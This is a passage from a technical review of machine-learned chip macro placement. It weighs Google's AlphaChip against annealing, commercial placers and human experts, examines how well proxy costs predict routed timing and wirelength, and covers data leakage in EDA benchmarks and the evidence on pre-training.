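The sum also favours AlphaChip by leaving out the pre-training that Google did before releasing the model. It also doesn't account for the fact that AlphaChip and annealing place only the macros, while Cadence's placer and RePlAce place the standard cells too.

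At Google Cloud's March 2025 prices, AlphaChip's hardware cost $33.06 an hour and annealing's cost $3.21, which comes to about $2,100 and $36 for this block. A chip company would readily pay $2,100 for a better layout, so cost alone is no reason to reject AlphaChip. But the same money would let an engineer run the annealer nearly 60 times from different random seeds and keep the best layout, or, excluding licence fees, try thousands of settings on the commercial placer.

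### Did the learned method get a fair run?

A fair comparison requires both methods to be well tuned, and Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego group did not do this for Google's method in 2023. The group used 26 processes to collect training data where Google had used 512, and eight GPUs where Google had used 16. Goldie and colleagues also say that training stopped early, after between 160,000 and 350,000 steps on the four blocks with published training curves. The model was still improving on two of those blocks, and training had gone wrong partway through on the other two.

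The San Diego group first replied that Google's published instructions did not ask for training to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. According to Markov, the group's later experiments found that longer training improved some chip metrics, worsened others and did not change the ranking. The group's first reply was reasonable, but a full rerun is better evidence.

In the late-2025 rerun, Cheng and colleagues used 256 collecting processes, doubled training to 400 iterations, and allowed the larger designs up to two more full attempts before declaring that training had failed. They kept to eight GPUs, and both sides cite the same 2022 Google paper on that choice. Goldie and colleagues cite its finding that more GPUs gave better final placements, with eight the largest number tested. Cheng and colleagues cite its explanation that eight GPUs help mainly by allowing a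 batch of 1,024 examples per training step. Google used the same batch size in 2021 with 16 GPUs.

The 2022 paper also indicates that extra collecting processes speed up training without improving the result. If so, using half as many processes as Google's 512 slowed the San Diego group's training but did not worsen its results. The group's hardware ran about 0.9 training steps per second, compared with 2.3 for Google's, and the group ran its jobs correspondingly longer.

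The best check uses Google's public test design, a 7 nm Ariane that comes with the Circuit Training code. Google's best published run has a proxy cost of 0.787 (lower is better). The San Diego group reached 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 when fine-tuning Google's model, so its training worked at least as well as Google's on this design. Annealing reached 0.750, and its estimated wirelength after cell placement was 14% shorter than that of fine-tuned AlphaChip. This is one block with 133 identical macros, so the full 512 processes might still make a difference on a larger block.

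Goldie and colleagues also argue that the weights in the proxy cost should change with the process node. That could explain part of the loss to Cadence and the human experts, because neither used the proxy cost, but it is a poor explanation for the loss to annealing, which minimised the same cost with the same weights.

The comparison can still fairly be criticised for leaving out the setup Google now recommends, which places the cell clusters with DREAMPlace instead of the force-directed method of the 2021 paper. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they were testing the published method, not a hybrid with a conventional placer that already works well. For someone choosing a tool today, the hybrid is the more relevant version. The group did run it on three designs during peer review, but the reviewers eventually advised against including it, so the results are in the group's public code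 repository and not in the journal article.

Goldie and colleagues also call it unreasonable to compare their method with the commercial placer, which they describe as closed-source software that was released years later and might have built on their work. But Cadence has shipped its placer since the 2019 versions of its layout tool, before Google's first preprint appeared in April 2020.

The 2019 version is the oldest of the three releases that Cheng and colleagues compared on the 7 nm Ariane. Its layout had 13% less wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip's (0.88 m against 1.01 m), but AlphaChip had better timing, with a TNS of −105.0 ns against −128.6 ns. The journal article reports the old version on this design only, although Markov, citing the group's repository, says quality and runtime barely changed between versions on Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group at 45 nm. The objection about dates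 therefore fails on wirelength, though the timing result favours AlphaChip.

### Google's blind study

Google has contrary evidence. According to Goldie and colleagues, in May 2020 the company compared its method with human experts and the latest versions of two leading commercial placers on 20 blocks of its TPU chips. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the anonymous layouts by their final quality metrics. A panel of seven layout experts then reviewed the rankings and the ties. Google revealed which method had produced each layout only after both rounds.

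The learned method beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts.

The study is well designed. The judges did not know which method had produced each layout, the engineers who did the first ranking knew the blocks, and the competing methods were current. The results are also unlikely to be due to chance. Two equally good placers would produce a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 about one time in 20, and at least as lopsided as 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000.

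Outsiders cannot check these results, however. The vendors' standard licences prohibit public comparisons with their tools, so Google has not named the two placers. The blocks are confidential, and Google has published the win counts without the metrics behind them. Goldie and colleagues do not state how long each placer ran, who tuned the commercial tools, or whether any of the 20 test blocks were among the 20 used to pre-train Google's model. Any of these factors could produce a large margin. The study also tested Google's own blocks with the tools of 2020, so even if its results are correct, they may be a poor guide to another company's chips.

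But the vendors' licences do not cover annealing, RePlAce or human experts. Madden, an academic, told Communications of the ACM that he was "perplexed" that Google had not run the public benchmarks itself.

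## Measuring the finished layout instead of an early estimate

Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the San Diego group's nine cases, yet AlphaChip had the better total negative slack (TNS) in five. Anyone judging a result therefore needs to know which metric it is based on and how closely that metric tracks measurements of the finished layout.

### Why placers work from estimates

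Measuring the finished layout takes too long. Chen and Han (2026), in *PPAPlace*, timed the stages of the OpenROAD flow on ten circuits with 33,000 to 427,000 cells. Estimating a layout's wirelength took under 36 seconds, while finishing the detailed routing took 3.7 hours on average. They needed 5,000 scored layouts to train their own model, and routing all of them in detail would have taken 48 days with 16 runs at once. *DiversePlace* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning placer, gives the same reason for training on an estimate.

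The usual estimate is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), the wirelength in Google's reward. For each net, it is

$$\text{HPWL} = (\max x - \min x) + (\max y - \min y)$$

A net with four pins at (2, 1), (8, 1), (2, 5) and (8, 5) has a half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) of 10, because the smallest rectangle around the pins is 6 units wide and 4 high. Wires on a chip run horizontally or vertically, so the shortest wiring between these pins is 14 units long, with one 6-unit line across the middle and a 4-unit line at each end. HPWL equals the length of the shortest wiring for nets with two or three pins, but underestimates it for many larger nets. It also gives every net the same weight, so a wire on the slowest path in the chip counts the same as one with time to spare.

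Macro-only wirelength applies the same formula but counts only the pins on macros, so a placer can compute it before any standard cell has a position. On Ariane, it scores the positions of 133 memories and leaves out the roughly 100,000 cells that connect to them.

Density and congestion, the other two terms in Google's reward, measure crowding. RUDY, a common shortcut for estimating congestion, spreads each net's estimated wire evenly over its rectangle. The net above would add 10 units of wire to an area of 24, or about 0.42 per unit of area. Adding up all the nets gives a map of where congestion is likely.

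*See it to Place it* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to guide a placer, argues for wirelength as a target. Shorter wires cut delay and power, many academic benchmarks lack the files needed to compute timing, and a full-flow result mixes the placer's merits with those of every later tool. These are good reasons to train on wirelength, but the finished layout should still be measured. When layouts of four designs went through detailed routing in the same work, OpenROAD in some cases failed to route the layout from one of the three random seeds, which a wirelength score would not show.

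### ChiPBench and the ariane133 example

Wang, Geng and colleagues built the ChiPBench benchmark in 2024 to test how well these estimates predict the quality of the finished layout. They placed the macros of 20 open designs with six methods and ran every layout through the full OpenROAD flow. They divided each result by that of OpenROAD's default macro placer, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The default placer places macros according to the RTL's hierarchy and data flow as well as wirelength.

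WireMask-EA, an evolutionary search, cut macro-only wirelength to 0.647 times the default, but its routed wirelength was 1.099 times the default. Layouts with an estimated wirelength 35% lower therefore ended up with 10% more wire. MaskPlace, a reinforcement-learning method that treats the layout as an image, had the worst macro-only wirelength of the six, at 1.681, but its TNS was slightly better than the default's, at 0.978. Over the whole benchmark, Chen and Han report a correlation of −0.08 between macro-only wirelength and worst negative slack (WNS), which is practically no relation.

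The estimated wirelength can fall while the real wire gets longer. Macros that sit close together in the middle of a block have short connections to one another, but they split the space left for standard cells into slivers, and the cells' wires have to detour around the macros. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* describes this pattern in layouts by DREAMPlace, which minimises a wirelength formula directly. On the five square designs that DREAMPlace completed, its routed wire was 37% to 97% longer than that of the language-model placer, which never optimises wirelength. The size of that gap needs some caution, because DREAMPlace's layouts also had more than 30,000 design-rule violations each, and a vendor's engineer would have changed the settings.

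Even after routing, a layout with shorter wires can have worse timing. AutoDMP, an NVIDIA tool that searches for good DREAMPlace settings, shortened the routed wire by about 17% compared with the default placer on ariane133, the 133-macro version of Ariane. But total negative slack (TNS) became about 3.2 times worse. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to the timing-repair step, which added fewer buffers to AutoDMP's layout.

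A buffer is a small cell that regenerates a signal partway along a wire. The delay of a bare wire grows roughly with the square of its length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. If a wire takes 100 ps, each half of it takes about 25 ps, so adding a 15 ps buffer in the middle cuts the total to about 65 ps. A layout that gets fewer buffers can therefore still have slow paths even if it has less wire overall. Crowded cells are one reason a layout gets fewer buffers, since the repair step needs free space near the slow path to insert a buffer or swap in a larger gate.

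The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Chen and Han reprint ChiPBench's figures for AutoDMP on ariane133, but in their table TNS is 1.76 times the default's, not 3.2 times. AutoDMP's TNS is worse than the default's by either figure.

According to *PlaceReasoner-Beta*, ChiPBench's floorplans are only about 30% full, compared with 60% to 70% in practice. The spare room lets later tools repair a poor macro placement, so the benchmark may understate the differences between placers and rank them differently than it would with fuller floorplans. On a ChiPBench processor block called bp_be, DREAMPlace had 14% better TNS than the default placer. On a bp_be floorplan filled to about 60%, DREAMPlace's layout had 63,393 design-rule violations. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the fuller floorplan is only the most likely explanation.

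### How well Google's proxy cost ranks layouts

Google's AlphaChip trains only on its proxy cost, so the value of that training depends on whether a lower proxy cost means a better chip. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the 7 nm Ariane. They finished 30 layouts that AlphaChip had produced after training from scratch, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by the quality of the finished layout.

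They used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of layouts. A pair agrees if the layout with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result. The coefficient is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. For routed wirelength, the rankings agreed on the order of about 305 pairs and disagreed on about 130, which gives a tau of 0.40. The table also includes the same test from the group's 2023 study, on the 45 nm Ariane.

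| Final result | τ at 45 nm (2023) | τ at 7 nm (2025) | Share of pairs ranked correctly at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| WNS | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| TNS | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | −0.010 | 0.058 | 53% |

If the proxy cost were unrelated to a result, the coefficient from 30 layouts would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 19 cases out of 20. The 7 nm coefficients for wirelength and power are outside this range, which indicates a real but modest relation. Those for timing are inside it and cannot be distinguished from zero, although a weak positive relation is possible.

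The proxy cost also predicts power better than timing, even though the choice of layout can affect timing far more. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* compared several macro placements for each of its designs and found that power typically varied by about 1.6% and total negative slack (TNS), a measure of timing, by about 80%.

The cut-off at 1.0 lowers these coefficients. Suppose a proxy reliably separates poor layouts from good ones but can't tell two good ones apart. A sample with both kinds would show a strong correlation, but it would weaken once the poor layouts were removed, because the proxy can't predict the differences that remain. Two of Cheng and colleagues' AlphaChip runs on this design had proxy costs of 0.964 and 0.965 but TNS of −355.0 ns and −164.1 ns.

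Goldie and colleagues made this objection to the 2023 study, along with several others:

- The correlation was weak but positive for every result except cell area, which Google treats as a fixed limit and does not optimise. Language models also train on a weak proxy, guessing the next word.
- The study kept only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9 and gave no reason. That cut-off excluded most of the group's own results.
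- It covered one design at 45 nm, where the congestion and density weights probably need adjusting.
- AutoDMP's developers used similar estimates and found that they do correlate with final results.

The 7 nm repeat answers the objection about the old node. The correlation improved for wirelength and power but fell for WNS, a timing measure, so the newer technology did not strengthen the link to timing. Cheng and colleagues also used the density weight that Google engineers had suggested. But the repeat covers only Ariane, whose macros are all identical, and only models trained from scratch. It also uses ASAP7, which is an academic kit rather than a factory's process.

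The repeat still had a cut-off, now at 1.0. This matters less than it first appears, because nine full AlphaChip training runs on this design all ended between 0.934 and 0.965. The method delivers good layouts, and a buyer choosing between two placers is also choosing among good layouts. A wider sample would instead test whether the proxy steers early training away from bad layouts. It probably does, but nobody in the dispute has published that test.

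The proxy cost predicts timing no better when the comparison includes other placers' layouts. In five of Cheng and colleagues' nine cases, the human experts' layout had the highest proxy cost of all the placers and also the best TNS, counting one tie. On the 7 nm Ariane, the human layout had a proxy cost of 1.461 and a TNS of −81.8 ns, while fine-tuned AlphaChip's had a proxy cost of 0.950 and a TNS of −105.0 ns. This rules out using the proxy cost to compare placers of different kinds, but lowering it could still help within one method, because human designers weigh things that the proxy leaves out.

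AutoDMP's contrary finding concerns a better-informed estimate, because AutoDMP scores layouts after placing the standard cells, while Google's cost is computed from a few hundred to a few thousand clusters. NVIDIA's *AutoDMP Optimizes Macro Placement for Chip Design with AI and GPUs* also describes a second step, in which the tool runs selected placements through a commercial flow to link the estimates to routed results. AutoDMP uses the estimates to shortlist placements and the finished layouts to choose among them. Its timing on ariane133 suggests that the second step is necessary.

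The comparison with language models is limited. Developers train these models to predict the next word but judge them on the tasks people want done. The equivalent for a placer is to judge it on the routed layout.

### How far through the flow a measurement has to go

Timing can sometimes be judged reliably before routing is finished. Chen and Han looked for the earliest point in the flow at which the ranking of layouts settles. They placed the macros of ten ChiPBench circuits in 20 ways each, by changing the settings of OpenROAD's default placer, and ran all 200 layouts through the whole flow. At each stage they compared the ranking by WNS with the final ranking, using Spearman's coefficient, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

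| Measurement | Average correlation with final WNS | Range over ten circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock tree | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 by definition | | 3.7 |

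Global routing assigns each wire a rough path through regions of the chip, and detailed routing then picks its exact tracks. Running the flow through global routing takes 12 minutes per layout, and the ranking at that point is nearly final. The 200 layouts came from one placer, so they may be fairly similar, which would lower every figure in the table for the same reason as the cut-off in the San Diego study. But the measurement after global routing still ranked them well, so wirelength and early timing fail mostly because of the measurements themselves.

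The result also means that a timing figure in an abstract is hard to interpret without knowing the stage at which it was measured. In Chen and Han's test, timing measured before clock tree synthesis was hardly a better guide to the finished layout than wirelength. The 2021 TPU figures fall between an early estimate and a final measurement, because Google took them after the commercial tool's placement optimisation, which includes a global routing pass but comes before the clock tree. Commercial tools may estimate timing better at that point than OpenROAD does, but Chen and Han did not test any. The San Diego group's figures come from the end of the flow.

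### Methods that aim at the routed result

Several recent papers still optimise wirelength but measure the outcome after routing, with mixed results. *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) gives DREAMPlace better starting positions. On a 7 nm Ariane, the routed wire was 2.3% shorter (959,926 µm against 982,089 µm). Worst negative slack (WNS) worsened to −263 ps, which the paper attributes to an objective that does not model timing paths.

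*MacroAgent* (2026) reports better results. It uses language-model agents to design algorithms that remove overlaps between macros after a rough placement. The resulting layouts waste less space between macros, which shortens the detours that wires must take. After place-and-route in Cadence's tool, WNS was on average 42.6% better than DREAMPlace's, and TNS was 68.3% better. This suggests that wirelength and timing can improve together, at least when the saving comes from removing detours. However, the comparison is with an academic placer known to be weak on timing.

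Another approach is to learn a better estimate. In *LaMPlace*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict later results from the distances between macros, and reported average improvements of 43.0% in WNS and 30.4% in TNS. Most of its training labels were timing estimates from before the clock tree was built, the stage that scored 0.05 above. Chen and Han's table, which uses figures from the LaMPlace paper, shows that on five ChiPBench circuits the method's WNS was 1.32 times the default placer's and its TNS was 1.36 times. The reported improvements are evidently over other methods, and OpenROAD's free default was still better on those circuits.

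Chen and Han changed the training labels by generating 500 layouts for each of ten circuits and running them as far as global routing. They then trained a neural network to predict timing from both a 64 × 64 map of the layout's density and wiring demand, and a graph of how the macros connect. The training loss included a penalty for ranking two layouts of the same circuit in the wrong order, because a placer depends more on the ranking than on the exact timing.

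The choice of training labels made a large difference. With the network unchanged, Kendall's coefficient for WNS was 0.13 after training on timing from before the clock tree was built and 0.31 after training on global-routing results. Training on detailed-routing results raised it only to 0.34 and took 18 times as much computation per layout.

DREAMPlace runs 200 iterations as usual, and then the program adds the network's predicted timing to the objective with a slowly growing weight. Because the network is differentiable, its gradient gives a direction in which to move each cell. A final stage nudges the macros for 30 more steps and places the standard cells again.

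On five circuits that the network had not trained on, worst negative slack (WNS) after detailed routing was on average 22% better than with the default placer, and total negative slack (TNS) was 51% better. Power stayed within 2%, and there were no design-rule violations. Three of the five circuits have close relatives among the training circuits, so the averages somewhat overstate how well the network generalises.

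A learned estimate can still go wrong when a program optimises heavily against it. On one processor, the final stage improved the true worst negative slack (WNS) for about 20 steps, and the network's predictions tracked it closely. After step 22 the true WNS got worse, as the layout became less like those in the training data. Chen and Han's program keeps the step with the best predicted timing, which limits the damage but still depends on the same network's predictions.

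Hand-designed methods can also give a better estimate. *Re²MaP* (2025) combines wirelength with a hand-written measure of how data flows between macros through the registers. In Chen and Han's table, it has 11% better WNS and 39% better TNS than the default, the strongest results among the earlier methods. Tests of learned estimates should include it as a baseline.

*PlaceReasoner-Beta* uses a language model to propose five placements, then routes only the most promising. Quick geometric checks first remove the bad ones, and a standard-cell placement tests the rest. The routed results guide up to four rounds of changes. On eight square floorplans, its total negative slack (TNS) after routing was 57.6% better on average than that of the best rival on each design. The rivals were all open or academic placers rather than commercial tools, and they received no routed feedback. The paper typically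 reports 12 to 14 minutes per design, which includes the language model's time but not the routing runs.

Engineers can also change the later tools so that they no longer optimise only for the estimate. In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), an AI agent rewrote the OpenROAD step that shortens wires by swapping cells, including distant ones. The new version records the estimated wirelength, then accepts a small increase wherever that makes the layout much easier to route. The goal was to shorten the routed wires, and on average the clock period and power also improved slightly.

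## Testing on unseen designs, other process nodes and larger blocks

Chen and Han tested their timing network on five circuits, three of which were closely related to circuits in its training data. Measuring after routing doesn't correct for that overlap. A test result helps predict performance on a new chip only if the test designs differ from the training designs as much as the new chip will.

### How chip data leaks between training and test sets

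Chip datasets contain many samples but very few circuits. Routed layouts take a long time to make, so researchers run a handful of open designs many times with different tool settings. The first CircuitNet dataset, introduced in *Open-Source Dataset for Machine Learning Applications in Electronic Design Automation (EDA)*, has more than 10,000 samples from six processor designs. Its 14 nm successor, *CircuitNet 2.0* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2024), has 10,791 samples from eight designs. Three small processor cores supply 3,456 samples each, together 96% of the total. They dominate because one layout of the smallest core takes about two hours to make, while one of the largest design takes nearly a week. Shrestha, Aversa and Savidis (2026), in *EDA-Schema-V2*, made about 7,800 layouts from 18 circuits by varying the clock period, the shape of the floorplan and how full it is.

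Leakage occurs when training gives a model information that it would not have in real use. Suppose someone shuffles the CircuitNet 2.0 samples and holds out a fifth for testing. For each small core, about 2,765 layouts would be in the training set and 691 in the test set. The model would then train on thousands of layouts made from the same code as each test layout, with slightly different settings.

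An invented example shows how much this can matter. Four designs have 100 layouts each. At 28 nm, the designs' average congestion is 2%, 5%, 9% and 14%, and tool settings change a layout's congestion by at most one percentage point from its design's average. At 14 nm, every layout is 4 points more congested. The model is a lookup table that identifies a design by its cell count and returns that design's average congestion in the training data. For a new design, it returns the average across the designs in the training data.

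| Split | Training data | Test data | Error of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sample | 80 layouts of each design at 28 nm | The other 20 of each | At most about 1 point |
| By design | All 28 nm layouts of three designs | All 28 nm layouts of the fourth | About 5 points on average, and nearly 9 for the most congested design |
| By node | All 28 nm layouts | 14 nm layouts of the same designs | About 4 points |

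The table contains no information about why wires get crowded, yet it looks accurate when the data is split by sample. A neural network that scores well on the same split may be doing something much more sophisticated or just the same thing, and the score is not enough to tell which.

Medical researchers have the same problem when scans of one patient end up in both the training and test sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives two warning signs: accuracy is far higher when the data is split by record than by patient, and the input data is enough to identify the patient. The second sign is nearly always present in chip data, since the cell count alone usually identifies the design. The remedy is to keep all the data from one patient, or one design, in the same set.

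A dataset's design count can include variants of the same design. CircuitNet 2.0 lists eight designs, but they are closer to five. RISCY-FPU is RISCY with a floating-point unit added, and the graphics processor and AI accelerator each appear in a small and a large version. The first CircuitNet has 54 netlists from six processors, so even a split by netlist would leave every processor in both the training and test sets. *CircuitNet 3.0* starts from far more designs, 8,659, and generates more than 15,000 instances, partly by mutating the code of existing ones. Any split of that data has to keep each mutant in the same set as its parent.

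Splitting by sample is legitimate for a narrower claim. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) counts related training and test samples as leakage unless the claim is about data related in the same way. For example, a team that plans to try 500 floorplans of one block can route 100 of them, train a predictor on those and use it to rank the rest. Testing on new floorplans of the same block is appropriate for that job. But most papers are meant to support broader claims. *Generalizable Cross-Graph Embedding for GNN-based Congestion Prediction* (2021) says that predictions are usually needed for completely new circuits, not for unseen cells of known ones.

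With so few designs, even a proper split by design can give unstable results. *LHNN* (2022), a congestion predictor, used 15 contest designs, 10 for training and 5 for testing, and random splits produced extremely different scores. The paper therefore considered all 3,003 possible splits and kept the one whose training and test designs had the most similar average congestion. This makes it easier to compare models, but it also selects the case in which the new designs look most like the old ones and discards the variation that a prospective user would most want to know about.

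*AiEDA* (2025) handles the problem better. It sorts 30 designs into large, medium and small, and draws from each group to get 19 for training, 3 for tuning and 8 for testing. The test set then covers the range of sizes without being matched to the training set on the quantity the model predicts.

### Predictors on new designs

Results on new designs depend heavily on what the model predicts. Jiang and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict the delay of each wire connection after routing from the positions of the pins after placement. They used 80 layouts of the two RISCY cores and the Vortex graphics processor for training, and 20 layouts of three other designs for testing. The network achieved an $R^2$ of 0.926, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A simpler network that ignored the connections scored 0.522. This is a strong result with a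 clean separation between training and test designs, but the task is favourable because the delay of one connection depends mostly on things close to it, which look much the same in any circuit on the same process.

For congestion prediction, Jiang and colleagues divided the data into general processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and AI chips, then trained on one group and tested on the others. The error below is the root-mean-square error divided by the range of values.

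| Training group | Samples in group | Error on CPUs | Error on GPUs | Error on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 10,464 | | 0.0805 | 0.0730 |
| GPUs | 170 | 0.0470 | | 0.0730 |
| AI chips | 157 | 0.0362 | 0.0562 | |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model generalises well between types of chip. That is hard to judge because the comparison has no figures for a model tested on new designs of the type it was trained on, so readers can't calculate how much performance drops on other types. The entry for GPUs to AI chips is also uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives a different value, 0.1379.

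In the GPU column, the model trained on 157 AI-chip layouts predicted congestion with 30% lower error than the model trained on 10,464 CPU layouts. The likely reason is that the GPUs and AI chips have between 43 and 376 macros each, while the three small cores that make up nearly all of the CPU data have three each. Thousands more layouts of a small core add no examples of wires routed through the narrow gaps between memories. A paper's sample count is therefore a poor guide to how well its model will generalise, and the number and variety of designs is a better one.

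Some quantities are easy to predict on any design, so a small error on them is less impressive than it looks. *A Self-Supervised and Cross-Design Netlist Power Model* (2026) reports an average error of 3.05% for a design's total power, rising to 5.00% when the model gets switching activity only from the RTL stage. But Shrestha and colleagues found that the tools' own early figures for total power and area already correlate strongly with the final ones, whereas early slack figures barely do. The correlation for power is partly due to big circuits using more power than small ones at every stage. Shrestha and colleagues propose these early tool estimates as the baseline that a learned predictor should beat, and a power model's error alone doesn't show that it does.

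Koh (2026), in *Critical Path Delay Prediction for Evolving Netlists*, found that the Wasserstein distance between training and test data was an effective predictor of how well a delay model transfers. This distance is roughly the least amount of shifting that would turn one set of data into the other. Before buying a tool, a buyer could apply the same idea crudely by checking whether their block's cell count, macro count and clock period fall within the ranges of the training designs.

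When a model performs poorly at first on a new design, the usual remedy is to fine-tune it on a little data from that design. *Painting on Placement* (2019) trained a congestion predictor for programmable chips (FPGAs) on all of its designs except the test design, then continued training with ten layouts of the test design. Accuracy improved, most of all on a hashing circuit. Most teams would accept making ten layouts for training if they expect to make hundreds.

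*ParaGate* (2025) applies the same approach to larger circuits. Its developers pre-trained a model on small and medium circuits to predict the electrical resistance and capacitance of wires, fine-tuned it on large circuits, and used a conventional tool for the remaining timing analysis. They report outstanding generalisation to unseen samples using 20% of the data from the large circuits. Those samples may come from circuits the model was fine-tuned on, so the result supports the fine-tuning method more than it supports transfer to a large block that was not in the training data.

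### Predictors on another process node

Changing the process node degrades results more, because the cells, wire widths and number of metal layers all change together. Hu and colleagues' congestion predictor lost more than half of its ranking score when moved from 28 nm to 14 nm, and almost as much in the other direction. The table gives the score after fine-tuning on increasing shares of data from the new node.

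| Transfer | No new data | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | Trained only on the new node, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm to 14 nm | 0.224 | 0.330 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| 14 nm to 28 nm | 0.258 | 0.353 | 0.421 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.548 |

Without new data, a rival predictor's score fell even more, from 0.512 to 0.168 at 14 nm. Hu and colleagues call this a cross-design test, although mainly the node changes. According to Jiang and colleagues, the original 28 nm and 14 nm collections share some similar CPU designs, so results could be worse on a new node with entirely new designs.

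Fine-tuning on 10% of the new data recovers about a third of the loss, and 50% recovers about nine-tenths. Hu and colleagues describe 50% as modest, but their 14 nm dataset has about 2,000 layouts, so half of it is about 1,000. At two hours each, the time for the smallest core, those would take about 2,000 machine-hours to produce. The percentages also refer to layouts rather than designs. If the 10% comes from all eight designs, the model has trained on every circuit in the test, which is the same leak as in the first table.

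Their table also leaves out a model trained on the same 10% or 50% of new data with no pre-training, which is needed to show what the old node contributed. *From Layout to Physics* (2026) includes that comparison. The study transferred models in both directions between two open process kits, SKY130 at 130 nm and GF180 at 180 nm, using 35 logic functions that both cell libraries contain. With 32 labelled examples from the new process, a pre-trained model predicted power at SKY130 as well as a model trained from scratch on 92. In the other direction, it did better than a model trained from scratch on 100. Gains were largest for timing and slight for the remaining three tasks. Pre-training on the old process can therefore save about two-thirds of the labelling, at least for some quantities. However, these results are for single cells on two mature processes, which are very different from a congested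 block at 7 nm.

Placement methods that rely on a learned predictor inherit its weaknesses. *CoEvoP&R* (2026) uses a language model to write and revise the formula that a placer minimises, with feedback from routing. On 7 nm ASAP7 designs, LaMPlace, which guides placement with a trained model, made the results worse, while both versions of CoEvoP&R still improved them. A short formula may carry over more easily because it has less capacity to fit the peculiarities of one node.

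### Learned logic synthesis

Logic synthesis tools shrink a circuit by applying a sequence of rewriting steps, called a recipe, and the best recipe differs from circuit to circuit. A policy trained on earlier circuits can suggest the next step. OpenABC-D, a dataset that Chowdhury and colleagues released in 2021, supports this kind of work. In *Retrieval-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Boolean Circuit Minimization* (2024), Chowdhury and colleagues combined a trained policy with tree search, which tries many recipes and scores the resulting circuits. They reported that on circuits unlike the training set, the policy could steer the search towards poor recipes, and the search did better without it.

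The remedy is to find the training circuit most similar to the new one and to give the policy less influence the further apart the two are, so that on a very unfamiliar circuit the program does something close to plain search. This limits the harm a bad policy can do, which would be useful in any learned optimiser. Google's placer has no equivalent. Its policy chooses every macro position on every block, and it relies on fine-tuning to handle unfamiliar blocks.

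Readers of a paper on synthesis should check whether it compares its method with the same search run without the learned part, on circuits from a family that was not in the training data.

### Google's case for pre-training

Pre-training is the reason to expect Google's method to generalise. Annealing starts from scratch on every block, whereas a policy can in principle improve with each block it trains on. Goldie and colleagues compare testing the method without pre-training to judging a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that has never seen a game.

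Goldie and colleagues rely on two experiments from the 2021 paper. On Ariane, an untrained policy took 48 hours to approach the layout quality that a pre-trained one reached in 6. On new blocks, quality rose with the number of blocks used in pre-training. Pre-training on 20 blocks took another 48 hours, so a single new block takes 54 hours in total with pre-training and 48 without it. Two new blocks take 60 hours with pre-training and 96 without, and the time saved grows with each further block. Pre-training therefore suits a company that lays out dozens of similar blocks a year.

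However, the 2021 paper demonstrated these benefits only in training time and proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues point out that it shows no gain from pre-training in the finished-layout metrics, which its headline claim is about.

### Independent tests of pre-training

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested pre-training by following Google's public instructions. For the Ariane block at each of three process nodes, they made seven variants by mirroring the block and moving its input and output pins clockwise around the edge by 3% of a side. They pre-trained a model on these variants, then compared three ways of placing the original block: training from scratch, fine-tuning their own pre-trained model, and fine-tuning the model Google released in 2024.

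All three took about the same time to reach a good layout. This contradicts the 2022 Google paper that both sides cite on hardware, which reported that training from scratch took five times as long. Pre-training did not clearly improve quality either. On the 7 nm Ariane, fine-tuning Google's model gave a proxy cost of 0.950, and nine runs from scratch averaged 0.949.

Ariane, however, is the smallest of the San Diego group's designs, and the results differ on the larger ones. The table divides the result of fine-tuning Google's model by the result of training from scratch, using figures from Cheng and colleagues' main comparison. The first ratio is for routed wirelength and the second is for total negative slack (TNS). A ratio below 1 means that pre-training helped.

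| Design | Macros | 45 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 1.07 / 0.44 | 0.98 / 1.89 | 0.99 / 0.57 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 0.69 / 1.24 | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.71 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.94 | Training from scratch failed |

On the two larger designs, pre-training cut wirelength by 6% to 31%, and on the 7 nm MemPool Group the method produced a layout only with pre-training. These are mostly single runs, and the results vary from run to run, especially for timing. But wirelength fell in every comparison, even though the model had trained on Google's TPU blocks, which do not resemble these processors. This is the best independent evidence that Google is right about pre-training, and it comes from its critics. The 2023 study trained only from scratch, so it understated the method's performance on large blocks, though even the fine-tuned version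 used more wire than Cadence's placer.

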